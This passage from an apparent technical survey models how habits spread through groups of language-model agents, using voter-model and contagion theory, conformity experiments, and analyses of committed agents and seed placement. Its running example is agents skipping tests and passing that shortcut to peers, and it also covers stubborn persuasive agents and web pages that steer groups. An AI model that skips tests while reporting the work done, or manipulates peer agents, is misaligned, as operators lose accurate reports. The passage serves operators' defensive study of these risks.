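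### Telling preference from influence

If a group of agents ends up with the same habit, they may have copied one another, or each may have preferred that habit from the start. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separates the two by fitting a formula to the agents' choices. The agents sat on a square grid, and each saw whether its four neighbours had the state "yes" or "no" before choosing its own. If s is the number of neighbours with "yes" minus the number with "no", the formula is

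log-odds of choosing "yes" = 2(h + J × s).

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The number h measures the agent's own preference and is 0 if it has none. J measures how much the agent follows its neighbours and is 0 if it ignores them.

De Nobili tested three small open-weight models at many settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In all three, h was much larger than J. At the lowest temperature, llama3.1:8b had the strongest tendency to follow neighbours, with a J of about 0.35, but its h was about 2.8. With these values, an agent whose four neighbours all chose "no" still chooses "yes" about 94% of the time, compared with 0% in the voter model. For phi4-mini:3.8b, J was close to zero at every temperature. De Nobili calls the resulting agreement "consensus by shared preference".

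The words "yes" and "no" probably explain part of this. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia used letters because the models they tested strongly preferred "yes". De Nobili swapped the meaning of the two words in half the runs, which cancels the preference in some averages but not in the individual choices. The prompt also asked the agent which state it would like to have, without giving it a reason to agree with its neighbours. This ratio of h to J is therefore a poor guide to other behaviours, but an operator can calculate the ratio for a particular quirk from ordinary test logs.

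Other experiments found much stronger peer influence. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. They added a preference term h to the S-curve, which becomes P(m) = (tanh(β(m + h)) + 1)/2. For many pairs, including more than 60% of those tested with Gemma 3 27B, agents that would choose one opinion from an even split stayed with the other if enough of them held it at first.

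The theory gives the strength of preference, h, that a majority can overcome. At β = 2, a large group can stay for a long time with the opinion its members individually prefer less if h is below about 0.27. At h = 0.27, an agent chooses its preferred opinion more than half the time even when only 37% of its peers hold it. So even if each agent behaves harmlessly when tested alone, a group may not give up a bad habit that most of its members already have.

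The curve also works to some extent for agents that exchange arguments. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied about 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents, that discussed mathematical problems or political statements for eight rounds. Unlike the sharers in Baumann and Starnini's cascades, these agents could change their minds repeatedly, and many did. El and colleagues fitted a formula of the same kind as De Nobili's, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly neighbours, and tested it on questions left out of the fit.

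El and colleagues scored the predictions so that always predicting "no change" from one round to the next would earn 50%. The formula scored between 75% and 86% for the next round and between 61% and 77% when predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions. For a group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored about 80% for the next round. It also reproduced how often groups kept, lost or reversed their majority, usually to within a few percentage points. But the same group often ended differently when they ran it again, so even with a good response curve, an operator can estimate the probabilities of a deployment's outcomes but can't forecast a single run.

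### When the quirk appears without any peers

The voter model starts with a set of seeds and adds none later. Real agents may adopt a quirk even when no peer shows it, because they share weights, instructions or a tool. The response measured at m = 0 is this baseline adoption.

A simple case is a straight line that does not reach from 0 to 1. Let a be the probability of adopting the quirk when no peer shows it and c the probability of not showing it when all peers do. The response is then

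a + (1 − a − c) × m/k.

At each update, the agent adopts the quirk with probability a, drops it with probability c, and otherwise copies a random neighbour. Physicists call this the noisy voter model, one of the variants Starnini and colleagues review.

In this model, a quirk that has disappeared from the group can return. With a = 2%, it comes back after 50 updates on average, which is five updates per agent in a group of ten. The long-run average share of agents with the quirk is a/(a + c), because independent adoptions and losses balance only at this share. With a = 2% and c = 8%, the average is 20%, regardless of which agents started with the quirk or how the network is connected. If c is zero, every agent ends up with the quirk, even if there was no seed.

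Seeds still matter for a while, and Holley and Liggett's method of tracing a behaviour back to its origin shows how long. At each step back, the trail now has a probability of a + c of ending at an agent that decided independently, and only trails that reach the start can lead to a seed. If all agents update at once and a + c is 10%, the effect of the seeds after ten rounds is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of what it would be under pure copying. After 44 rounds it is below 1%. Every seed's effect shrinks by the same factor, so Even-Dar and Shapira's ranking for a given deadline stays the same, but choosing the best seed makes less and less difference.

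Baseline adoption also makes it easy to mistake a common cause for copying. Suppose the operator switches all ten agents to a new model, and three of them begin to skip tests on the same day. If the new model skips tests in 30% of cases when it has no peers, three is the expected number even if the agents have never read one another's reports. Cutting the links between them would then not reduce the skipping, but a clearer instruction or a different model might.

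The operator can tell the two apart by running the test with an empty folder as well as with nine ordinary reports. If the shortcut is common with the empty folder but rare with the ordinary reports, the other agents' reports are suppressing it. The group may then be safe in normal operation but adopt the shortcut after a restart that clears the folder. If the shortcut is common in both cases, the agents' shared preference outweighs what they read.

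### Which calculation the response permits

The shape of the plot determines which of the earlier methods an operator can use. If the curve changes with the number of neighbours, as it did for Baumann and Starnini, none of the formulas apply directly, and the operator has to simulate the network with a separate curve for each number of neighbours. For about a dozen agents, a computer can still solve the equations covering every combination of agents with the quirk, because they work with any measured response. If the curve starts above 0 and ends below 1, neither extinction nor takeover is permanent, and the useful quantities are the number of adopters at the deadline and the chance that the number ever exceeds a limit.

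| Plot of adoption against m/k | Likely mechanism | What the operator can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 0 to 1, the same for every k | Copying without bias | Exact takeover probabilities and the best seeds, from degrees or linear equations |
| Curve from 0 to 1 that fits one bias r for every k | Copying with bias | For r above 1, greedy seeds with the 63% guarantee; for r below 1, simulation without a guarantee |
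| Tilted line that starts above 0 or ends below 1 | Copying plus independent changes | Expected adopters and best seeds for a deadline; long-run share from the two ends of the line |
| S-curve | Following the majority | Simulation of whole seed sets with the measured curve; no greedy guarantee |
| High baseline and little slope | Shared preference or another common cause | Expected adopters from the baseline alone; a seed ranking is of little use |

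## Agents that never change their behaviour, and where they sit in the network

A seed in the voter model can lose the quirk at its next update, but some agents in a deployment never will. An agent will keep running only the tests for the file it changed, whatever other agents report, if its fixed instructions require this shortcut or fine-tuning has trained it into the model. Such an agent is a committed agent, known as a zealot in the voter-model literature. A document that many agents load and nobody revises has the same effect.

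### One committed agent without an opponent

If one agent in a connected network is committed to the quirk and no agent is committed to the ordinary behaviour, the quirk eventually spreads to every agent. The quirk cannot die out, so the only absorbing state is the one in which all agents have it.

In the ten-agent workspace where everyone reads everyone, a quirk that starts in one agent able to revert spreads to the whole group one time in ten. If that agent is committed, the quirk always spreads to the whole group, after 139 updates on average, or about 14 per agent. A committed agent's position in the network affects only how long this takes. In the star of one orchestrator and nine workers, a committed orchestrator converts the group in 28 updates on average and a committed worker in 202.

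The wait can be much longer if agents dislike the quirk. When every agent reads every other and gives the quirk half the weight of the ordinary behaviour (r = 0.5), the wait with one committed agent among ten averages about 1,760 updates, and it grows exponentially with the size of the group. In a large deployment that restarts every week, a disfavoured quirk may never spread far beyond the committed agent.

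### Committed agents on both sides

If each behaviour has at least one committed agent, neither can disappear. Every other agent keeps switching, and in the long run it shows the quirk for a fixed share of the time. In *Opinion control in complex networks*, Masuda (2014) calculates these shares from a system of linear equations. Each uncommitted agent's share is the average of the shares of the agents it reads, where an agent committed to the quirk counts as 1 and an agent committed to the ordinary behaviour counts as 0.

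Take an orchestrator O that exchanges reports with four workers, A, B, C and D. A and B also read each other. A always takes the shortcut and D always runs all the tests. The equations for the other three are:

- O = (1 + B + C + 0)/4
- B = (O + 1)/2
- C = O

The solution is 60% for O, 80% for B and 60% for C. Tracing a behaviour back to its origin, as Holley and Liggett did, gives the same numbers. Each trail now ends at the first committed agent it reaches, and for B that agent is A 80% of the time. Which of the other agents had the quirk at first makes no difference in the long run, because the trails no longer lead back to the start.

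The position of the agent that always runs the tests matters a great deal:

| Agent that always runs all tests | Shortcut in O | Shortcut in B | Shortcut in C | Shortcut in D | Average of the agents that can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 60% | 0% (fixed) | 67% |
| B | 50% | 0% (fixed) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| O | 0% (fixed) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

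If every agent reads every other agent, the position of the committed agents makes no difference. When *a* agents are committed to the quirk and *b* to the ordinary behaviour, Masuda's equations give each remaining agent a long-run probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) of showing the quirk. With one agent committed to the quirk and two to the ordinary behaviour, an average of one third of the group therefore shows the quirk, whether the group has ten members or ten thousand.

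The quirk's share can swing widely around such an average. In the ten-agent workspace with one committed agent on each side, the number of the other eight agents with the quirk is equally likely to be anything from zero to eight, so an operator who looks once may find it in all of them or in none. The swings shrink as the number of committed agents grows. According to *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007), the time a balanced group needs to move a given distance from an even split grows exponentially with the number of committed agents. In a group of 100, the standard deviation of the quirk's share is 29 percentage points with one committed agent on each side and 12 points with ten on each side.

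### Which agents a permanent source should reach

The source of a quirk may also be outside the group, for example on a web page that only some agents read. Masuda and several later studies model such a source as a committed agent with a limited number of readers, and examine which readers would give it the most influence. Agents with many neighbours are then slow to convert, because the source is only one of many things they read. If an orchestrator reads nine workers and the web page, it copies the page in one update out of ten, whereas if a worker reads only the orchestrator and the page, it copies the page half the time.

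For the ten-agent star, with no agent showing the quirk at first, the equations give these averages:

| Updates per agent | Agents with the quirk if only the orchestrator reads the page | Agents with the quirk if only one worker reads the page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Brede, Restocchi and Stein (2018), in *Effects of Time Horizons on Influence Maximization in the Voter Dynamics*, found the same change of ranking on networks of 100 members, where a rival source reached ten randomly chosen members. With one update per member left, the best ten readers were the members with the fewest neighbours. With five updates left, they were members with a middling number of neighbours, and with thirty, they were the hubs. At the shortest deadline, the best choice beat a random one by at most 5%.

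Hubs are usually, but not always, the best readers for a source in the long run. In a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers, Masuda found that several scientists with few links would have served one source better than the largest hub. Choosing readers by calculation instead of by number of links helped most when influence ran in one direction.

Brede and colleagues also found that the source should reach the same members as its rival if at least 70% of members already agree with the source and the deadline is not too distant. An operator whose agents mostly still run all the tests should therefore send a reminder to the same agents that read the doubtful web page.

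Some agents may be attached to the shortcut without being fully committed to it. Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues (2020), in *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model*, model this with a probability q that an agent refuses to copy the behaviour a source promotes. If everyone reads everyone, resistant agents should receive more of the source's influence per head than the others as long as q is below

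1 − 1/(1 + s/ρ)²,

where ρ is the share of resistant agents and s is the total weight of the source's links divided by the total weight of the links among the agents. Suppose a fifth of the agents resist reminders to run all the tests. If s is 10%, the operator should favour the resistant agents up to a q of 56%. If s is only 2%, the limit falls to 17%, and above it the reminders do more good with agents that are easier to persuade. Reminders are wasted on a fully committed agent. The operator has to rewrite its instructions, replace it or stop others from reading it.

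### Committed agents in groups of language models

Passaro and colleagues also tested the effect of position in the network by simulating agents that remember their last five meetings. The simulations used responses the team had measured from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The agents play the naming game, in which two linked agents meet and each chooses one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ.

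For the tests with committed agents, Passaro and colleagues placed 10,000 agents on a network and filled the memories of the ordinary ones with meetings in which everybody used the same word. The committed agents always used the other word. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that converted the group in at least half of 200 runs. They measured it for eleven word pairs, in both directions, on a very uneven network with a few large hubs and on a nearly even one. The medians were:

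| Position of the committed agents | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most neighbours | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest neighbours | 34.9% | 15.4% |

Counting links instead of agents removes most of the difference between positions. On the uneven network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have 55 neighbours on average, compared with 8.6 for all agents, so they account for about 16% of link ends. A random 16% of agents account for the same share. The 35% with the fewest neighbours have four or five each and account for about 17%. On the nearly even network, the share of link ends is about 13% for all three positions. The typical threshold therefore seems to depend on how often ordinary agents meet a committed one, which an operator can estimate from message logs.

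The results behind the medians differ widely between models and words. In Llama groups, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to displace the less preferred word in six of nine pairs, so their position in the network hardly mattered. For two other pairs, the group abandoned one of the words without any committed agents. In QwQ groups, by contrast, three pairs had a word that was displaced only when at least 97% of the agents were committed to the other, even with those agents at the hubs. For one of these pairs, "young" and "old", fewer than 0.1% of the agents, placed at the hubs, were enough to displace the other word.

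The number of randomly placed committed agents needed for a takeover also depended on the network. In the table below, the preferred word is the one a group usually settles on when any two of its agents can meet.

| Model | Preferred word, four neighbours each | Preferred word, everyone meets everyone | Other word, four neighbours each | Other word, everyone meets everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
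| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

An operator who tests Phi-4 agents in a group where everyone meets everyone would thus expect a takeover to need more than twice as many committed agents as it does on the sparse network. Passaro and colleagues conclude that such tests can overstate robustness. Llama and QwQ were exceptions. Llama resisted better on the sparse network when it held its preferred word, and the network made no significant difference when it held the other word. QwQ showed no clear trend when it held its preferred word. Tests in which everyone meets everyone also cannot show whether an agent's position matters, because all the agents have the same position.

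Without committed agents, the network mainly affected how quickly groups agreed. QwQ groups took up to twelve times as long to agree when each agent had four neighbours as when any two agents could meet. The network changed which word usually won in only two of 42 combinations of model and word pair, both with GPT-4o.

### Limits of these thresholds

The naming game differs from the voter model in that it rewards agreement and gives agents a memory. One committed agent will always eventually convert the rest in the voter model without bias if nobody opposes it, but a committed group in the naming game can fail indefinitely if it is below the critical share. An ordinary agent that switches to the new word soon meets others that still use the old one and loses points, which probably draws it back. Agents that copy a testing shortcut get no such reward for matching, unless they have to combine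 their work and incompatible habits cause errors.

The four models are also old. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), networks of agents tried to agree on a colour, and GPT-5.6 Sol chose a different colour from most of its neighbours far less often than the other models did. Agents that follow their neighbours so closely may resist a scattered minority of committed agents better, but give in more easily once committed agents make up most of their neighbours. Passaro and colleagues' thresholds therefore need remeasuring before anyone applies them to current models.

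Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, questions whether the network matters. Dhayalkar measured how eight small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, revised their stated confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer, then simulated 10,000 agents that responded in the same ways. The network's connectedness explained almost none of the variation in the final beliefs. Each model's own drift and the wording of the messages determined those beliefs, and groups built from four of the models became confident of false claims. The study measured the connectedness of the whole network, not the position of committed agents, so it does not directly contradict Passaro and colleagues. But it fits the noisy voter model, in which whom agents read matters less when they often change their behaviour on their own.

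### Thresholds vary with the group and the rival habit

An earlier study, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of 24 or 48 agents where any two could meet. The share of never-changing agents needed to displace a group's established name ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, a single agent in its group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2 70B. Groups tended to settle by themselves on the stronger of two names, which was harder to displace than the weaker one.

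Tests of a single agent may not show which name is stronger. Llama 3.1 70B chose the letters Q and M about equally often at first. But after one history of two failed meetings it chose M 85% of the time, while after the same history with the letters swapped it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this add up over many meetings, and the group settles on M more often.

Group size also affects which word agents settle on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured the responses that Passaro and colleagues later reused. In small groups, chance early on could lead the agents to settle on either word. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, Llama agents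 preferred one word individually, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. An operator who tests a habit on five agents may therefore wrongly predict what fifty would do.

The critical share also varies with group size and with which habits are competing. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured it for every pair among eight emotion words. In large groups of DeepSeek agents, 3% committed agents were enough to replace one word with another, while the reverse change needed more than 63%. A group that resists a direct change may still make it in two steps, through a third word that is easier to reach. But fewer than 10% of the two-step routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change, and these depended on a few words and transitions.

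A third word can lower the threshold even if no agent promotes it. An operator therefore learns little about a habit's resistance to one rival by testing it against another, and needs to test again after adding an option to the agents' instructions. The study also suggests that if agents hold firmly to a bad habit, it may be easier to move them first to a harmless intermediate habit and then to the right one.

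### Finding and limiting committed agents

The agents to check first are those that have many readers and probably have a fixed habit. Agents with their own long instructions, a specially trained model or no access to colleagues' reports are likely to have one. The response test can confirm this, because an agent that takes the shortcut in nearly every run, even when all nine reports show full test runs, is effectively committed. Its share of contacts then roughly indicates the danger.

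Reducing the number of agents that read a hub limits the damage if the hub itself is committed to a quirk. *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem* (2024) studied a voter-type model in which one option is better than the other. Committed agents at the hubs of a very uneven network could drive the group to the worse option, but on a more even network they could not prevent agreement on the better one. However, evenness may have a drawback. In Passaro and colleagues' medians, the critical share was higher on the nearly even network when the committed agents were the best-connected ones, but lower when they were chosen at random or had the fewest neighbours. The nearly even network also had fewer links per agent, so evenness may not be the only cause. Reducing a hub's readership makes most sense where the hub is the most likely source of a quirk, for instance because it is the only agent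 that reads outside material.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found in theory and in experiments that a single stubborn and persuasive agent can take over a group of language-model agents. Three changes made this harder: more ordinary agents, more resistance to peers, and less trust in suspect agents. A small extension of the voter model illustrates all three. Suppose ten agents all read one another, and one is committed to the shortcut. In one update out of ten, each of the others follows its own instructions and runs all the tests; otherwise it copies another agent. On average, 50% of the others then take the shortcut, compared with 100% if they only copied. With 100 agents instead of ten, the average is only 8%. If the others in the group of ten give the committed agent's reports half the usual weight, the average falls from 50% to 35%.

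More resistance also makes it harder for agents to agree on anything. Abedini and colleagues therefore prefer to lower trust during the discussion, and only in agents that look suspicious. In their experiments, this protected the group while preserving cooperation.

A committed agent can also protect a group. If one agent always runs all the tests and none is committed to the shortcut, the voter model predicts that any accidental shortcut will eventually die out, even after it has reached the other nine agents. This takes as long as an agent committed to the shortcut would take to spread it to the whole group, so in the star the shortcut dies out fastest when the orchestrator is the committed agent. A shortcut that agents favour takes much longer to die out, so a committed agent works best alongside a change that makes the shortcut less attractive.

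Such an anchor can be a script instead of a language model, provided that it runs the full tests and posts its report in the same folder and format as the agents, and that they treat it as a fellow agent. Its behaviour must be right, because a well-connected position also amplifies errors. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) finds that very uneven connections can spread incorrect information as strongly as correct information. When the testing procedure changes, the operator has to update the anchor first, or it will keep pulling the other agents back to the old procedure.

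## Where agents that reason depart from random copying

An agent in the voter model copies a neighbour without considering what it copies. A single neighbour with the quirk can be enough to pass it on, the quirk's content affects copying only through the bias r, the agent's own past has no effect, and all agents follow the same rule. Agents that weigh reasons can violate each of these assumptions, and some of these violations also remove the guarantee for greedy seed selection.

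### When one example is not enough

An agent may ignore a shortcut in one colleague's report but adopt it once three colleagues use it. Sociologists call this kind of spread complex contagion. In simple contagion, one contact can be enough, as with a cold.

Banerjee and Moghaddas looked for complex contagion among language models in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They told Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and asked whether it accepted the forecast too. The model cannot check the forecast against what it has learned, and changing the predicted temperature makes the forecast more or less plausible.

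The probability of acceptance followed an S-curve: it was practically zero with no peers, rose steeply around a threshold and levelled off close to one. The threshold is the number of peers at which acceptance becomes more likely than not, and it was higher for less plausible forecasts. For a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the threshold was 2.1 peers for a plausible forecast, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one.

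Banerjee and Moghaddas then put 30 agents on a network and started some of them off believing the forecast. At each step, the model chose whether each undecided agent would believe it, based on the share of that agent's neighbours that did. They compared two networks with the same number of links. In the clustered network, 60% of the pairs among an agent's neighbours were linked to each other, compared with 20% in the random one. A second set of claims concerned the next day's commuting time.

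| Model and claim | Average final share of believers, clustered network | Average final share of believers, random network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, temperature | 67% | 43% |
| Mistral, temperature | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen, commuting time | 62% | 48% |

Individual runs varied widely. In the first row, a randomly chosen run on the clustered network beat one on the random network about 68% of the time, and in the other two rows about 60% of the time. It was also uncertain whether the claims would succeed. The network has little effect on whether a forecast spreads if agents accept it from almost anyone or almost no one.

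A simple example shows why clustering helps a quirk spread. Suppose that agents on a ring each read the two nearest agents on each side, and adopt a quirk once two of these four show it. If two adjacent agents start with the quirk, the next agent along reads both and adopts it, the one after that also reads two adopters, and the quirk spreads round a ring of any size. If 1,000 agents are each linked to four random others instead, there is less than a 1% chance that any agent reads both of two linked seeds, so the quirk almost never spreads. In the unbiased voter model, a quirk that starts with two of 1,000 agents has a 2/1,000 chance of taking over on either network.

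A quirk that agents copy only after seeing it in more than one other agent is most dangerous when it starts in a close-knit team. In the star of one orchestrator and nine workers, a worker could never pick up a quirk that it must first see in two other agents, because each worker reads only the orchestrator.

### Why greedy selection has no first step

Suppose that 20 workers read agents A and B and adopt a quirk only if both show it. Adding B to an empty seed set spreads the quirk to none of the workers, but adding B to a set that already contains A spreads it to all 20, so the returns from seeding B increase instead of diminishing.

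Picking A or B first gives greedy selection no advantage. If two other agents, C and D, each have one reader that adopts after a single example, greedy selection with a budget of two seeds will choose C and D. That produces four adopters, including the seeds, whereas A and B would have produced 22. With 200 workers, the best pair would produce 202 adopters and greedy selection would still produce four, so the method doesn't guarantee any fixed percentage of the best result. Comparing every pair of seeds would solve this example, and 100 agents form only 4,950 pairs. But if agents need three examples, there are 161,700 groups of three to compare, and the count keeps growing as agents need more examples.

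No other fast algorithm does much better in general. *Parameterized Approximability of Maximizing the Spread of Influence in Networks* (Bazgan, Chopin and colleagues, 2013) studies agents that adopt once a fixed number of their neighbours have done so and never revert. In a network of n agents, a single seed that converts nobody already achieves at least 1/n of the best possible result. The paper proves that fast algorithms can hardly improve on this guarantee, whether all agents need at most two adopting neighbours or each needs half of its neighbours. The limit holds even for algorithms whose running time grows arbitrarily fast with the number of seeds, as long as it grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Like most such results, it depends on a standard assumption of complexity theory.

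The proof starts from another hard problem, deciding whether there are k agents such that everyone else reads at least one of them. Its network includes a huge group of agents that begins to adopt only after every member of a first group has adopted. Seeds must therefore reach the whole first group to win the huge one, and otherwise they win almost nobody. If agents adopt only when all their neighbours have, the problem is easier with few seeds, because a fast algorithm achieves at least 1/2ᵏ of the best result with k seeds, or a quarter with two.

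In a small system, an operator can still simulate every seed set with the measured responses.

### When the guarantee survives

For some agents, each additional peer that has adopted a quirk adds less to the chance of copying it. Mossel and Roch (2009), in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*, proved that if every agent responds this way, each additional seed also adds less to the expected number of adopters in the whole network. Kempe and colleagues had conjectured this and proved it for special cases. Under this condition, greedy seed selection achieves at least about 63% of the best possible result.

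As in the linear threshold model, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 at the start and adopts the quirk permanently once its response to its neighbours reaches that number. Here, though, the response need not be the weighted share of its neighbours that have adopted. The proof compares the same four runs as Durocher and colleagues' proof for the voter model: one from seed set S, one from seed set T, one from all their seeds combined and one from the seeds they share. Every agent that adopts in the combined run must also adopt in the run from S or the run from T.

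Using the same random numbers in every run doesn't achieve this. Suppose an agent's response is 0.5 to the adopters in the run from S, 0.5 to those in the run from T and 1 to all of them together. If it draws 0.7, it adopts only in the combined run. Mossel and Roch reverse the draw in one of the smaller runs, so that 0.7 becomes 0.3. Whatever the agent draws, it now adopts in one of the two smaller runs. To preserve the comparison with the shared seeds, they first let the quirk spread from those seeds with the ordinary draws. They reverse the draws only in the last stage, when they add the seeds that belong to T alone.

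The condition is also necessary. For any response without diminishing returns, Mossel and Roch show how to build a network where the number of adopters also lacks diminishing returns, much like the example of the workers who read A and B.

The condition requires each further neighbour with the quirk to add no more to the response than the one before, and an operator can check this on the response plot. Existing measurements differ on whether this holds. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, first let 23 open-weight models answer exam questions alone, then told them that peers had chosen a particular wrong answer. The models gave up 11.2% of their correct answers when told of one such peer and 22.8% when told of four who agreed. The first peer accounts for about half of the effect of four, which fits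 diminishing returns.

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), by contrast, Llama3-70B conformed 32.6% of the time when three of six other agents agreed, and 69.9% of the time when all six did. The second three agreeing agents raised conformity more than the first three, with a large jump when the last dissenter disappeared. In that experiment, the peers outside the majority gave other answers, whereas the lone peer in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment had nobody to contradict it. Greedy selection may therefore be safer for a habit with no rival than for one that must displace an ordinary behaviour.

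The theorem assumes that adopters never revert. For agents that can, Mossel and Roch point to Kempe and colleagues' version with fresh thresholds.

### What the quirk is and who shows it

The bias r describes how attractive a quirk is with a single number, but agents also respond to who shows it and why. In the Boston experiments, a plausible forecast needed only 3 endorsing peers if the prompt called them experts, but 9.4 if it called them unreliable. Mistral rejected even plausible forecasts from ten unreliable peers. Background information mattered as well. Qwen accepted a forecast of 22 °C fairly easily on an ordinary day but needed far more peers if the prompt mentioned a heatwave or a cold snap.

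Banerjee and Moghaddas measured all 27 combinations of three levels of plausibility, three kinds of source and three personalities. The curves had nearly the same shape once shifted to a common threshold, and adding the three separate effects explained 92% of the variation in the thresholds for Qwen and 80% for Mistral. They think the common factor is coherence, meaning how well a claim fits what the agent already believes. If this pattern also holds for work habits, an operator could measure one full curve and then estimate only how far each circumstance shifts it.

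Reasons persuade agents more than confidence does. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers when four wrong peers only stated their answer. Adding a one-line reason raised the figure to 24.9%, while adding a claim to be certain lowered it to 18.6%. A single dissenter with the right answer reduced the figure to 15.3%, but a dissenter with a different wrong answer made little difference.

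The models also gave in more often when they were less able to check the answer. Four wrong peers overturned 22.8% of correct answers on a broad exam, 54.8% on hard science questions and 71.0% on recall of obscure facts. An agent can find out whether a program works by running the tests, but it usually cannot check a colleague's remark about what a client prefers. The same agents may therefore need one response curve for shortcuts in testing and a quite different one for reporting style.

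Even meaningless group labels can change how often a model copies its peers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, 12 models that answered without reasoning adopted the wrong answer of unanimous, unlabelled peers 13.3% of the time. When the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and the peers to "Group Green", the rate fell to 4.2%. Averaged over three kinds of labels, including AI against human and one model family against another, the rate was 16.7% for peers from the model's own group and 7.6% for outsiders.

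The rate rose further, to 21.4%, when an outsider with the right answer was added to a wrong majority from the model's own group. In the voter model, by contrast, a neighbour without the quirk can only make copying it less likely. Among agents that reason, a reviewer from another vendor's model family could therefore strengthen the habit it criticises. Agents can also form groups without an operator's help, as in a 2026 incident involving the platform Hugging Face, when agents began to call themselves "the swarm".

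### Agents that remember their own position

In the voter model, an agent with the quirk and one without it respond the same way to the same neighbours. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, tested whether this holds for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each prompt gave the model a yes-or-no question, its own supposed earlier answer and the percentage of its ten peers that disagreed, then asked for a final answer. The questions asked about values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions or intentions concerning green energy, responsible AI and compulsory vaccination.

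The probability that an agent changed its answer followed an S-curve again, but the threshold depended on its earlier answer. The table gives the thresholds converted to the share of peers who say yes.

| Question about | An agent that said yes switches to no below | An agent that said no switches to yes above |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 37% | 93% |
| Intentions | 24% | 84% |
| Beliefs | 31% | 68% |
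| Opinions | 20% | 62% |
| Values | 15% | 63% |

The two percentages in each row would be equal for any rule without memory, including biased copying. Between the two percentages, this model usually keeps whatever answer it had. This is hysteresis, where a state depends on how it came about. GPT-4o mini was much easier to persuade, and a dissenting minority was enough to change its answer, so the effect may be weak in other models.

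Hysteresis creates another problem for greedy selection. When half of its peers show a habit, an agent that already has the habit keeps it, but an agent without it does not adopt it. Neither the agent's own past nor that much peer support is enough alone, but together they are, just like A and B for the 20 workers.

Banerjee and Moghaddas found hysteresis in whole groups. They measured a second curve for agents that already believed a forecast and had to choose between keeping and abandoning it. They then slowly raised and lowered the share of agents permanently committed to the forecast. The belief usually caught on only after the committed share had become substantial, but everyone kept believing as that share fell, even when no committed agent was left. By their measure, the gap between the rising and falling paths was largest for implausible forecasts, at 0.25 for both models. For plausible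 forecasts, it was 0.07 with Qwen and zero with Mistral.

Some of this persistence would also occur under random copying, since a quirk that every agent has cannot disappear. But under random copying, a single committed agent would have been enough to spread the quirk. The experiment also never introduced agents committed to rejecting the forecast, so it shows that the agreement does not decay by itself but not how much opposition would end it. Once most agents have adopted a habit, an operator should still expect it to persist after its source is removed.

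### Agents that follow different rules

The instructions that give an agent its personality can matter more than anything its peers do. In the Boston experiments, credulous agents accepted both the plausible and the implausible forecast from a single peer. Sceptical and hardened agents never accepted either, however many peers did. Only trusting agents, who fell between these extremes, distinguished between the two.

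Models differ just as much without any assigned personality. When four peers gave wrong answers to the exam questions, Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models changed between 1.8% and 83.7% of their correct answers. The number of parameters did not predict how often a model changed its answers. Models with more knowledge changed fewer, but Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, which changed the fewest on the exam, still changed 63% of its correct answers about obscure facts.

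Agents committed to the ordinary behaviour, meaning they never adopt the quirk, block its spread more effectively in complex contagion than under random copying. On a ring where each agent reads the two nearest agents on each side, random copying lets the quirk pass a single committed agent, because the agents on either side of it read each other. If agents need to see two examples before adopting the quirk, it cannot pass, and two committed agents confine it to the stretch between them.

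Several features of the Boston study limit how far its results generalize. The networks had only 30 agents, the two models had about 3 and 7 billion parameters, and each decision was a single word. Only one belief spread at a time, without a rival. The standard instructions also told the agent to accept a claim if "enough trusted peers" did, which may partly explain the threshold. The network runs treated one believer among two neighbours the same as five among ten, although Baumann and Starnini found that the same share can have very different effects in groups of different sizes. The study therefore provides better evidence for the advantage of clustered networks than for the size of that advantage.

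### Does explicit reasoning make agents harder to sway?

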